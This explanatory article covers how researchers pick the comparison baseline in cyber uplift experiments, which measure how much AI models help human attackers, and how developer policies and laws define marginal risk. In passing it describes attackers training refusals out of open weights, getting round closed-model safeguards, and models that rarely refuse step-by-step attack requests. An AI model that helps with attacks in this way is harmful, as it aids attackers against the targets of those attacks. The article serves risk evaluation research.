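# Choosing the counterfactual baseline in cyber uplift experiments

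## What an uplift experiment compares

A cyber uplift experiment measures how much an AI model helps people carry out computer attacks. Researchers set the same hacking tasks for two groups, one with the model and one without. The difference between their results is the *uplift*, the improvement in attack success, speed or cost that access to the model gives over a stated comparison. AI developers and governments use these results to help judge how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands. The size of the uplift depends on both the model and the resources that researchers allow the group without it to use.

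The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, lists several conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, an American research nonprofit, applied the word to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, associated it with harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants involved.

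### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model's *weights* are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model produces for a given input. An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A *closed model*, such as Anthropic's Claude, can be used only through its developer's service, so the developer can refuse or record requests, ban users or withdraw the model.

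A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up all of these controls. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists the inability to revoke access or monitor use among the properties that distinguish open models, along with wider access, easier customisation and the option of running the model on one's own hardware. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops many casual users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that a determined attacker can still get a copy from someone who downloaded it earlier. According to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. In 2023, Meta released its first LLaMA model only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence,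 and the weights leaked within weeks.

A developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release, so any estimate of the harm must come before the release to inform the decision.

### The basic experiment

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical experiment, run at RAND and commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of linked steps that makes up a whole attack. Half of the participants had AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically trained participants. Most of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. Almost nobody finished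 the harder chains with or without AI, and a task that nobody can finish will show no uplift whatever the comparison.

Among the novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times faster. This difference was not statistically significant, and it also deserves more caution than the completion rates because it compares only the people who finished. Random assignment makes the two full groups similar, but the finishers may still differ because AI may have helped some weaker participants finish. Results like these also become outdated quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI capabilities of April 2026 make attacks much more widely available than the models of 2025 did.

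Refusals make uplift experiments harder to interpret for open models. Half of the RAND participants with AI met a refusal, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Someone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away, so a trial using a closed model with safeguards may understate the uplift from an equally capable open model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls for evaluators to measure the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights by further training.

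The participants who work without the model are the *control group*. They stand in for what a real attacker would do if the model did not exist, which no experiment can observe directly. The *baseline* is the set of resources that the researchers assume an attacker has without the model under study. A control group can be a poor copy of the baseline. Suppose that the attackers who worry a government routinely use published *exploits*, meaning code or procedures that use a software flaw to gain access or control, but the rules of the experiment forbid them. The control group will then do worse than those attackers would, and the experiment will overstate the uplift. Randomisation does not fix this, since it only ensures that the groups with and without the model resemble each other. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests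 of chemical and biological risk. They write that the usual control condition of basic internet access without AI may not reproduce the risk that actually exists without the model.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions. One set of participants works with ordinary tools such as search engines and documentation, another works with AI, and the AI also attempts the tasks by itself. The last condition shows whether the human contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. This design improves on two groups, but it still includes only one version of what the attacker would otherwise do, which is to use conventional tools.

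### Marginal risk

An experiment measures the gain to particular people on particular tasks. A decision about release concerns a wider quantity, *marginal risk*: the risk added by releasing a model, over the risk that exists without that release. Kapoor and colleagues put this idea at the centre of the debate about open models. Their complaint was that researchers would show an open model producing something dangerous without checking whether the same thing was already easy to get. A model that gives out biological information adds little if the information is on Wikipedia. For any kind of misuse, they ask the analyst to take six steps:

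1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defences.
5. Assess how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

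Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The one cyber study, by Seger and colleagues in 2023, dealt with malware and did not compare open models with information already on the internet or with closed models whose safeguards an attacker had bypassed. Kapoor and colleagues did not take this as a refutation. A study without a baseline may still describe a real danger, but it cannot show that openness increases the danger. In late 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

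Under the framework, the analyst chooses the comparison. Marginal risk can be relative to existing technology such as web search, to closed models, or to a hypothetical restricted release of the same model, for example through a monitored service. Kapoor and colleagues add that an analyst who chooses a restricted release has to examine how well its safeguards work, because people get around those too. Sometimes a restricted release actually precedes the release of the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, broader access through a service followed, and the weights were released last.

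Other definitions of marginal risk fix the comparison in advance, but they use different baselines. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) counts cyber threats that AI introduces or amplifies "beyond traditional attack methods", which amounts to a comparison with a world before modern AI. NTIA's definition is much stricter. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is greater with open weights than with each of three alternatives: closed weights, non-AI technology or less capable AI models, and the weights already in circulation. An open model that merely matches one released last month could therefore carry a large marginal risk by Guo and colleagues' definition and none by NTIA's.

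Neither definition is enough to decide whether to release a system. NTIA says that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk, because people judge each release against existing risk that includes the earlier releases.

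### The vulnerability-detection example

Kapoor and colleagues analyzed one cyber threat, the automated detection of software vulnerabilities, with possible attackers ranging from lone hackers to states. On existing risk, they noted that sophisticated attackers already automate the search for flaws. Fuzzers, which bombard software with unexpected input until something breaks, have done this for many years. They also named Metasploit, a free framework of packaged exploits that users can run with a few commands. Defenders can run detection tools too, pay outsiders to report bugs, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.

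Kapoor and colleagues looked for evidence that open models had added to the existing risk. They knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools ran on open models. To compare open and closed models, the paper shows the responses of Llama 2, an open model, and ChatGPT to the same flawed code. Both identified the buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. A programmer checking their own work would make the same request, so the developer of a closed model could not easily tell an attacker from an honest user, and monitoring would be less useful than it seems. Language models could also help defenders, for instance by widening the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool. They concluded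 that the marginal risk was low.

The conclusion that the risk was low was reasonable in February 2024, but the evidence was thin. The single piece of code was only an illustration, and the comparison with older tools was argued without testing a fuzzer and a model on the same software. Metasploit is also an imperfect match for the threat, since it is mainly used to attack flaws that people have already found. The conclusion rested on two stated assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Models have improved a great deal since then, and open ones now trail closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The six steps are still usable, but nobody should apply the low-risk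 conclusion to a current model without repeating the analysis.

### Five baselines

Without the model under study, an attacker could use five main alternatives. The most familiar is web search, which offers documentation, tutorials and accounts of past attacks. The second is ready-made attack tools, such as Metasploit and vulnerability scanners, which check systems automatically for known kinds of flaw. The third is published exploits, which provide working code for known flaws and remain useful until every owner has installed the fix. Fourth, someone with money but no skill can pay a hired attacker. Fifth, the attacker can use another AI model, either a closed one, accepting its monitoring and refusals, or an older open-weight one.

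Web search is an *add-on baseline*, a resource that attackers keep using alongside the model. Both groups in the experiment should therefore have it, because giving it only to the control group would understate the uplift. A hired attacker is a *replacement baseline*, an option that someone would use instead of the model. To measure uplift over a replacement, researchers need a separate group that uses it to do the tasks. Closed models are usually replacements as well. Attack tools and published exploits are mostly add-ons, because a model can help its user choose and run them, but a novice who would otherwise rely on Metasploit might well use the model instead.

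In its simplest form the calculation is a subtraction:

*uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the baseline*

With an add-on baseline, the success rate with the model includes whatever the attacker achieves by combining the model with the baseline tools. For time or money, uplift is the baseline amount minus the amount spent with the model, since attackers want to spend less.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to define uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. A ratio has no units, so it is easier to compare across tasks, and it becomes infinite when unaided people never succeed, which they treat as a sign of a new capability. But a ratio can mislead when the baseline is low. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a fivefold uplift and a rise from 50 to 90 per cent is less than twofold, yet the second produces ten times as many additional successes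 for the same number of attempts. With a near-zero baseline, one more lucky success in the control group can also halve the ratio. The difference between the two success rates is safer for estimating how many more attacks would succeed, and it helps to report both rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

To see how much the baseline matters, suppose that 60 per cent of novices complete a certain attack with a new open-weight model. The numbers are invented:

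- Web search as the baseline, with 20 per cent succeeding: 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points of uplift.
- A closed model as the baseline, with 60 per cent succeeding: 60 − 60 = 0.

Both results are correct for the same model and the same novices. If the closed model's developer bans one of those novices, and that person has no access to a comparable model, their uplift goes back to 40 points.

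## Deciding whose alternatives count, and as of what date

The baseline can differ even between two novices who take the same test, so before running an experiment, researchers have to specify who the attacker is, what decision the result will inform, and the date on which they assess the alternatives.

### The attacker

An alternative belongs in the baseline only if the attacker could use it. For instance, criminals sell working exploits, but an attacker who cannot pay or does not know the sellers cannot get them.

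A novice working alone has little money and few contacts, so the realistic alternatives are mostly free: web search, published exploits, tools such as Metasploit, and whatever AI models the novice can access. Some free resources may still be unusable in practice, because published exploits often need adapting to a particular target and the largest open-weight models need hardware that few individuals own. Hiring an attacker costs money, and a novice would have trouble telling a competent one from a fraud.

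A criminal group can pay for malware, stolen passwords or a specialist to do what its members cannot, and it can open a new account if a developer bans one. Its baseline is high, so a model may change the cost and number of its attacks more than the chance that any one attack succeeds. Google DeepMind modelled cyber risk this way in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, asking how far a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks.

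A state team has skilled staff, time, and sometimes exploits for flaws that nobody else knows about. Comparing a model against web search would reveal almost nothing about how much the model would help such a team. The right comparison is with the team's own people and tools, which outside researchers cannot observe. Researchers can recruit professional security testers as stand-ins, but the testers will lack the secret exploits, so the experiment will probably overstate the uplift.

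Most developers have focused on novices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared its members' safety policies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and found that they generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although it acknowledged that such attackers might be capable of the greatest harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its most serious risk level includes help that lets a well-resourced expert use novel methods against hardened targets. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations.

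The Frontier Model Forum also left open how to weigh a small gain for many attackers against a large gain for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release raises the success rate of 5,000 novices by 2 percentage points and each makes one attempt. On average, that adds 100 successful attacks. If the same release raises a state team's chance of disabling a power grid from 30 to 50 per cent, it adds only 0.2 successful attacks on average, but this may still be the worse outcome. A single average over all attackers would hide the difference, so it is better to calculate uplift for one chosen type of attacker.

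### The decision

The baseline also depends on what would happen if the developer decided otherwise.

| Choice facing the developer | What attackers would have otherwise | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights or release nothing | Every other tool, service and model | The best alternatives within this attacker's reach |
| Publish the weights or offer a monitored service | The same model, with refusals, monitoring and bans | The service as attackers can really use it, including ways round its safeguards |
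| Publish these weights when others are already downloadable | The open-weight models already in circulation | The best of those models, after the same effort to remove refusals and improve performance |

Confusing the rows leads to wrong conclusions even when the measurements are correct. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 per cent of novices succeed with the published weights, 45 per cent with the same model behind a monitored service, and 20 per cent without the model. The model adds 40 percentage points in all. The monitored service alone would add 25 of these, and publishing the weights adds the other 15. Giving 40 as the danger added by publishing the weights overstates it, and giving 15 as the danger of the model leaves out most of it.

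The "release nothing" baseline also needs a time limit, because another developer may publish an equally capable model later. Holding back would then only delay the risk, though the delay can still be valuable. AISI describes the lag of open models behind closed ones as time for defenders who have the best closed models to prepare. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore estimate the extra attacks that release would enable in the months before an equally capable model appeared, as well as the uplift on the day of release.

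### The date

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines by date. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. Only the post-AI baseline rises whenever someone releases a better model.

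Developers' safety policies use baselines from different dates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. For novel biological and chemical weapons, the baseline in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which would include GPT-4. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no year and uses a baseline "without generative AI" for all its misuse thresholds, including the one for cyber.

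In cybersecurity the baseline date would matter even if AI did not improve, because people keep publishing flaws, exploits and fixes. IT Brief New Zealand reported in 2026 on Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's example was Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers a great advantage, but one that finds it today adds nothing because scanners and existing models can find it too.

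"2021 tools" is a poor baseline for a cyber experiment. Read literally, it means the control group would have no exploits or scanner updates published since 2021, and a model would get credit for merely passing those on. Google DeepMind's wording avoids this problem by excluding generative AI from the comparison and keeping everything else up to date.

### What the developers' frameworks specify

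*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how AI companies use post-AI baselines. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These references vary considerably in strength. OpenAI's framework has a section headed "marginal risk", while Amazon's mentions only other publicly available research and tools, which may or may not include AI models. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used.

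Part of the inconsistency comes from developers using one baseline to decide whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous and another to decide what safeguards it needs. An earlier Frontier Model Forum report, from June 2025, described how Anthropic then used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge a model before adding safeguards, but could reconsider the safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones.

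The table gives each developer's wording on cyber capability. The rows for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft follow the Frontier Model Forum's list of thresholds as of January 2026.

| Developer | Wording on cyber | What the developer compares with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" | Public resources such as internet search; no explicit mention of AI models |
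| Google DeepMind | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe harm | A world without generative AI; other public models count when it judges the remaining risk |
| Meta | "Automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft, "High" level | "meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled actor's ability" to carry out highly disruptive attacks | Current tools and information, including open-weight models |
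| OpenAI, "High" level | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | No stated baseline; a competitor's release can change the safeguards required |

Google DeepMind's policy shows the two stages most clearly. The company decides whether a model reaches the cyber threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When it then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google DeepMind could therefore report both that a model had crossed the threshold and that releasing it would add little risk. For open models, the policy also allows weaker protection of the weights if the company judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

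OpenAI is less clear about the baseline for cyber than for biology. It tracks a category of risk only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools, and it gives 2021 as an example date for those tools. Its cyber thresholds give no date. At the "Critical" level, a model can build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human help. This threshold tests what the model can do, so the evaluator needs no control group. It still involves a comparison, because what counts as "hardened" changes as defenders improve. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached this level.

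Anthropic has moved furthest from its original position. According to Williams and colleagues, its first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government. An October 2024 revision widened this to any case in which another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The policy in force since July 2026 contains no cyber threshold. Anthropic describes how it assesses and mitigates cyber offence in a separate document, written to comply with California law.

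### What the laws count

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), each developer must describe how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds, so the law sets no common baseline for them. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk does include a baseline, because it excludes information from a model if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival's chatbot. In effect this is a pre-AI baseline, but it applies only to information, not to attacks that a model carries out by itself.

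The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used a test of causation instead. Harm done by a human attacker would count against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it and reasonable precautions could have prevented it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. A substantial-factor test does not automatically excuse a developer because the attacker could have used another model. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

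The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats theft of a model differently from misuse. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6, on security, as permitting a developer to compare its model with open-weight ones. This is sensible, because a thief gains little from stealing weights when equally capable ones are free to download. They find it less clear whether a developer may also relax its safeguards against misuse because a competitor's are weaker. METR quotes the Code's requirement that risk tiers be measurable and based on model capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. This requirement leaves the choice of baseline to the developer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both the Code and SB 53, puts a model in the lowest cyber tier if its help is "equivalent to publicly available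 resources", but does not specify whether those resources include other companies' models.

### The case for a post-AI baseline

Those who count existing models in the baseline argue that a decision should be judged by what it changes. If an equally capable model is already public, an attacker refused by one developer will use that model instead, so the safeguards cost the developer money and inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone. Anthropic also warns that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the leading models.

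Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning is intuitive but question its assumptions. The total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain no extra advantage from using the two models together. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely, since models with different strengths can do more harm in combination than either could alone. A well-known product with relaxed safeguards may also reach people who would never have looked for an obscure one.

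The developer must also establish that the competitor's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards. Companies struggle to measure even their own models, and a competitor's published scores may come from different tests or exaggerate its performance. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks do not explain how developers would make these checks.

These doubts are much weaker when the existing model has open weights. A developer can run the same cyber tests on it as on the new model, without relying on a competitor's claims or guessing at its safeguards. Switching from one open model to another is also easier than moving from a chatbot to a model the user has to run. A post-AI baseline is therefore better supported when a developer compares one open-weight release with another than when it uses a rival's closed service to justify weakening its own safeguards. In either case, attackers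 might still combine the models.

### Small steps that add up

The main objection is that risk accumulates, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Suppose a developer may publish a model if it raises novices' success rate by less than 5 percentage points over the best open model available. Novices succeed 20 per cent of the time without AI, and each new release adds 4 points. Every release complies with the rule, but after ten of them the success rate is 60 per cent, three times what it was without AI. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members use the method, calls it "risk creep".

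The rule is also easy to exploit. A developer with a model that adds 8 points could pass twice by publishing a weaker version first. The whole rise of 40 points also happens faster with more developers. If five of them each publish two such models a year, and each model builds on the last, it takes one year.

One careless developer can also cause the problem suddenly. If it publishes a model that raises the success rate from 20 to 60 per cent in one step, the marginal risk of every equally capable model falls to zero, and all other developers have grounds to relax their safeguards. Williams and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry.

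Defenders of the post-AI baseline can answer that the accumulated risk is real but that no single developer can undo it. If the developer of the tenth model had held it back, the success rate would still have been 56 per cent, so 4 points is the right figure for that decision. A fixed baseline also stops distinguishing between models once those available far exceed what people could do in 2021. Every competent new model will then show a large uplift, even one weaker than those already in circulation. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI, and may be impossible for one company to sustain if others do not follow it.

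I think both sides are right about different questions. A developer can use the post-AI figure to see what one release would change. Governments and defenders need the pre-AI figure to see how much more dangerous the world has become, and a limit on the total has to use it. Reporting both takes little extra work once an experiment has a group without AI and a group with the best existing model. For the tenth release above, the developer would report 4 points over the previous open model and 40 points over a world without AI, with the date of each comparison.

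Proposals from researchers and companies only partly address the risk that developers will relax safeguards in response to one another. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. OpenAI may relax safeguards after a competitor's release only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announces the change, and stays more protective than the competitor. Two developers who both kept to this last condition could not drive each other's safeguards down, but both could still follow a third who ignored it.

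Anthropic comes closest to committing to report both. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If the comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the risk report. But the policy guarantees this treatment only for the threats it lists: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Cyberattacks are not on the list, so Anthropic might not report both figures for a cyber capability.

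## Web search as the baseline

The control group in an uplift experiment can usually search the web but not use AI, which approximates Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes an early cyber example. In June 2023, participants with varying technical experience played hacking war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources.

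### What the control group may use

Two studies can both report a web search baseline and still give their control groups different rules. A search engine leads to documentation and tutorials, but also to vulnerability scanners, published exploits and sometimes a complete solution to the task, so researchers have to decide whether participants may download and run what they find or only read it. Allowing downloads gives the control group, in principle, the same free tools as a real novice, although a beginner may not know that the tools exist or which words to search for. Under a read-only rule, the control group represents people who would never download a hacking tool, and few attackers are like that.

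Published solutions can also distort the comparison. Many experiments use *capture-the-flag challenges* (CTFs), practice hacking tasks that participants solve by recovering a hidden string, and players often post walkthroughs of old ones. A control group that finds the walkthrough will do far better than it would against a real target. The same walkthrough may also be in the model's training data, so the experiment could overstate or understate uplift. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by using 17 previously unreleased challenges at a university competition.

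### Keeping AI out

Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a control group with ordinary access to Google is already using AI. One of the clearest procedures for preventing this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices, some with AI and others with only the internet. The researchers used firewalls to block AI sites and the AI summaries in search results, listed the resources participants could and could not use, and logged searches throughout the 39 sessions.

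A firewall covers only its own network. A participant with a phone can still ask a chatbot, so researchers also need supervision, screen recordings or both. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues recorded each participant's virtual desktop during an online experiment on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. They excluded three of the 51 participants, one for submitting an empty write-up, one for submitting an irrelevant write-up, and one for running the program when the rules allowed only reading its code. Such recordings catch forbidden tools on the desktop but would miss someone typing questions into a second computer.

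When control participants use AI anyway, the measured uplift shrinks. Trial researchers call this *contamination*. If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses the model, and gains as much from it as the group that is supposed to have it, then:

*measured uplift = (1 − c) × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)*

Suppose that 60 per cent of novices succeed with a model and 20 per cent without it, but a quarter of the control group cheats by using the model. The control group's success rate rises to 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30 per cent, so the measured uplift is 30 percentage points instead of 40. If the researchers can tell from logs what fraction *c* of the control group cheated, they can recover the true uplift by dividing the measured one by 1 − *c*, which here gives 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40. The correction fails if the cheats differ from everyone else, for instance because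 they were the ones who were stuck.

Removing participants who cheated can bias the comparison. If struggling participants are the most likely to cheat, removing them leaves a stronger control group, and the comparison is no longer between two randomly chosen groups. It is better to keep everyone in the group the researchers assigned them to, and to report the figure corrected for cheating beside the raw one.

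Contamination is most severe when researchers borrow a comparison group they did not supervise. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) compared one student who was new to hacking and had an AI agent with 29 people who had tried the same Austrian challenges the year before. Only 31 per cent of the 29 said in a survey that they had no experience of integrating AI into their work. The study is useful for describing how the student learned, but its comparison does not measure how much the agent added over working without AI.

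Even a well-supervised control group may include people who learned to hack with AI. CyLab Security Academy (2026), which runs hacking competitions for students, compared its records from 2021 to 2026. The pattern was steady for four years, showed early signs of change in 2025 and no longer held in 2026. New entrants arrived better prepared, but students who returned after AI tools became widespread improved at nearly half the rate of those who had returned earlier. The median time until a hard challenge was first solved fell to five minutes. Researchers who use competition records to sort recruits into novices and experts may therefore be sorting them partly by their use of AI.

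Taking AI away from people who are used to it does not make them work as hackers did in 2021. Basque and colleagues deliberately recruited people who had already used language models for reverse engineering, so their control condition removed a familiar tool. Some participants may have done worse without it than if they had never come to rely on it, which would make the uplift look larger.

These difficulties raise the question of whether researchers should block AI at all. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people who had run uplift experiments, define such experiments by their comparison with a "status quo". For a novice in late 2026, the status quo is a search engine that answers questions with AI. Blocking AI therefore suits a pre-AI baseline, but gives the control group too little help if the baseline is meant to include AI.

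### How long participants have

Searching is slower than asking a model, so the time limit affects the uplift. The invented figures below show how one task can produce three different uplift results.

| Time limit | Success with the model | Success with search only | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| 4 hours | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| 12 hours | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

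With a one-hour limit, almost nobody finishes, so the model looks useless. With four hours it looks transformative, and with twelve the web search group has nearly caught up. The twelve-hour result is closest to the situation of an attacker with no deadline. The four-hour result matters more when speed decides the outcome, such as when an attacker tries to exploit a newly announced flaw before defenders install the fix. Researchers can avoid choosing a single limit by recording when each person finishes and reporting the share finished over time.

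More time does not always close the gap between web search and AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a set of computer-based biology tests in which novices had up to 13 hours for a task. Access to language models still raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The exception was a test of long virology questions, where novices with only the internet did about as well as those with AI.

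### What a search baseline leaves out

Web search costs almost nothing to use as a baseline, because participants need only a browser, and other laboratories can repeat it. Researchers do not have to buy stolen tools or deal with criminals, and the control group learns only what is already public. Search also approximates what a novice working alone would have, but it is a poor baseline for criminal groups and state teams, which already have skilled people and better tools.

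Uplift over web search alone is an upper limit for attackers who have a better alternative, such as hiring someone or using an older AI model. Attackers would choose whichever option worked best for them, so adding options can only raise the baseline or leave it unchanged.

The effect of add-on tools is less predictable. Giving both groups scanners and published exploits could shrink the uplift by helping the people without a model, or increase it if only those with a model can work out how to use them.

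### Meta's test of Llama 3

The best-known test of an open-weight model against search is in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024), which studied Llama 3 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with a technical background but no such expertise. Each spent an hour without a language model on a challenge from Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty and were encouraged to use Llama 3 through a chat window.

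The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scanning the network through finding and exploiting a vulnerability to gaining higher privileges on the machine. Novices completed 22 per cent more phases with the model than without it and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer with the model and saved less than two minutes a phase. None of the differences in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase with or without the model.

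The 22 per cent gain is relative, and the absolute gain was probably small. If the 31 novices had averaged one phase each without the model, a 22 per cent rise would mean about seven extra phases across the group.

One recorded exchange helps explain why search was a strong baseline. A participant asked Llama 3 about vulnerabilities in an HP JetDirect printer and the purpose of port 161. The model listed default passwords and weaknesses in SNMP, a protocol for managing devices on a network. A search engine would have led to much the same information. Experts complained that the model was good at suggesting next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try.

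The main weakness of the design was that everyone worked without the model first, so any improvement in the second hour could have come from practice. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and list two problems that may have reduced the measured improvement. Some sessions ran into participants' meetings, which left them short of time with the model, and some participants were reluctant to interrupt its long answers because they wanted the observers to have complete output. Reversing the order for half the participants would have balanced out the effect of practice.

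The Llama 3 researchers state that their study could detect only large effects. Their conclusion that the model gave no significant uplift over search is therefore correct but weak, because the study could easily have missed a moderate gain for novices. The participants also did not train the model further or connect it to hacking tools, as an attacker with the weights could.

The comparison also varied within the paper. Wan and colleagues compared Llama 3 with other AI models for phishing and concluded that it was unlikely to pose a greater risk than existing alternatives, but for hacking by people they compared it only with search. The paper therefore doesn't show whether Llama 3 helped novice hackers more than other chatbots available in 2024 would have.

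### Comparing generated code with the open internet

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues found a clearer gain over the internet by testing a narrower kind of help. A script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who runs other people's code. The researchers built eight simple attack tasks, divided each into steps and had experts check that people could complete them. The ten models they tested rarely refused requests for one step at a time, even when the same models flagged the safety concern in a separate test.

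In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-generated code and others with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis compared the groups task by task and estimated a 59 per cent chance that a person with the code would outperform a person without it, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46 to 72 per cent, so the result was not statistically significant, which Che and colleagues attribute to having only eight tasks.

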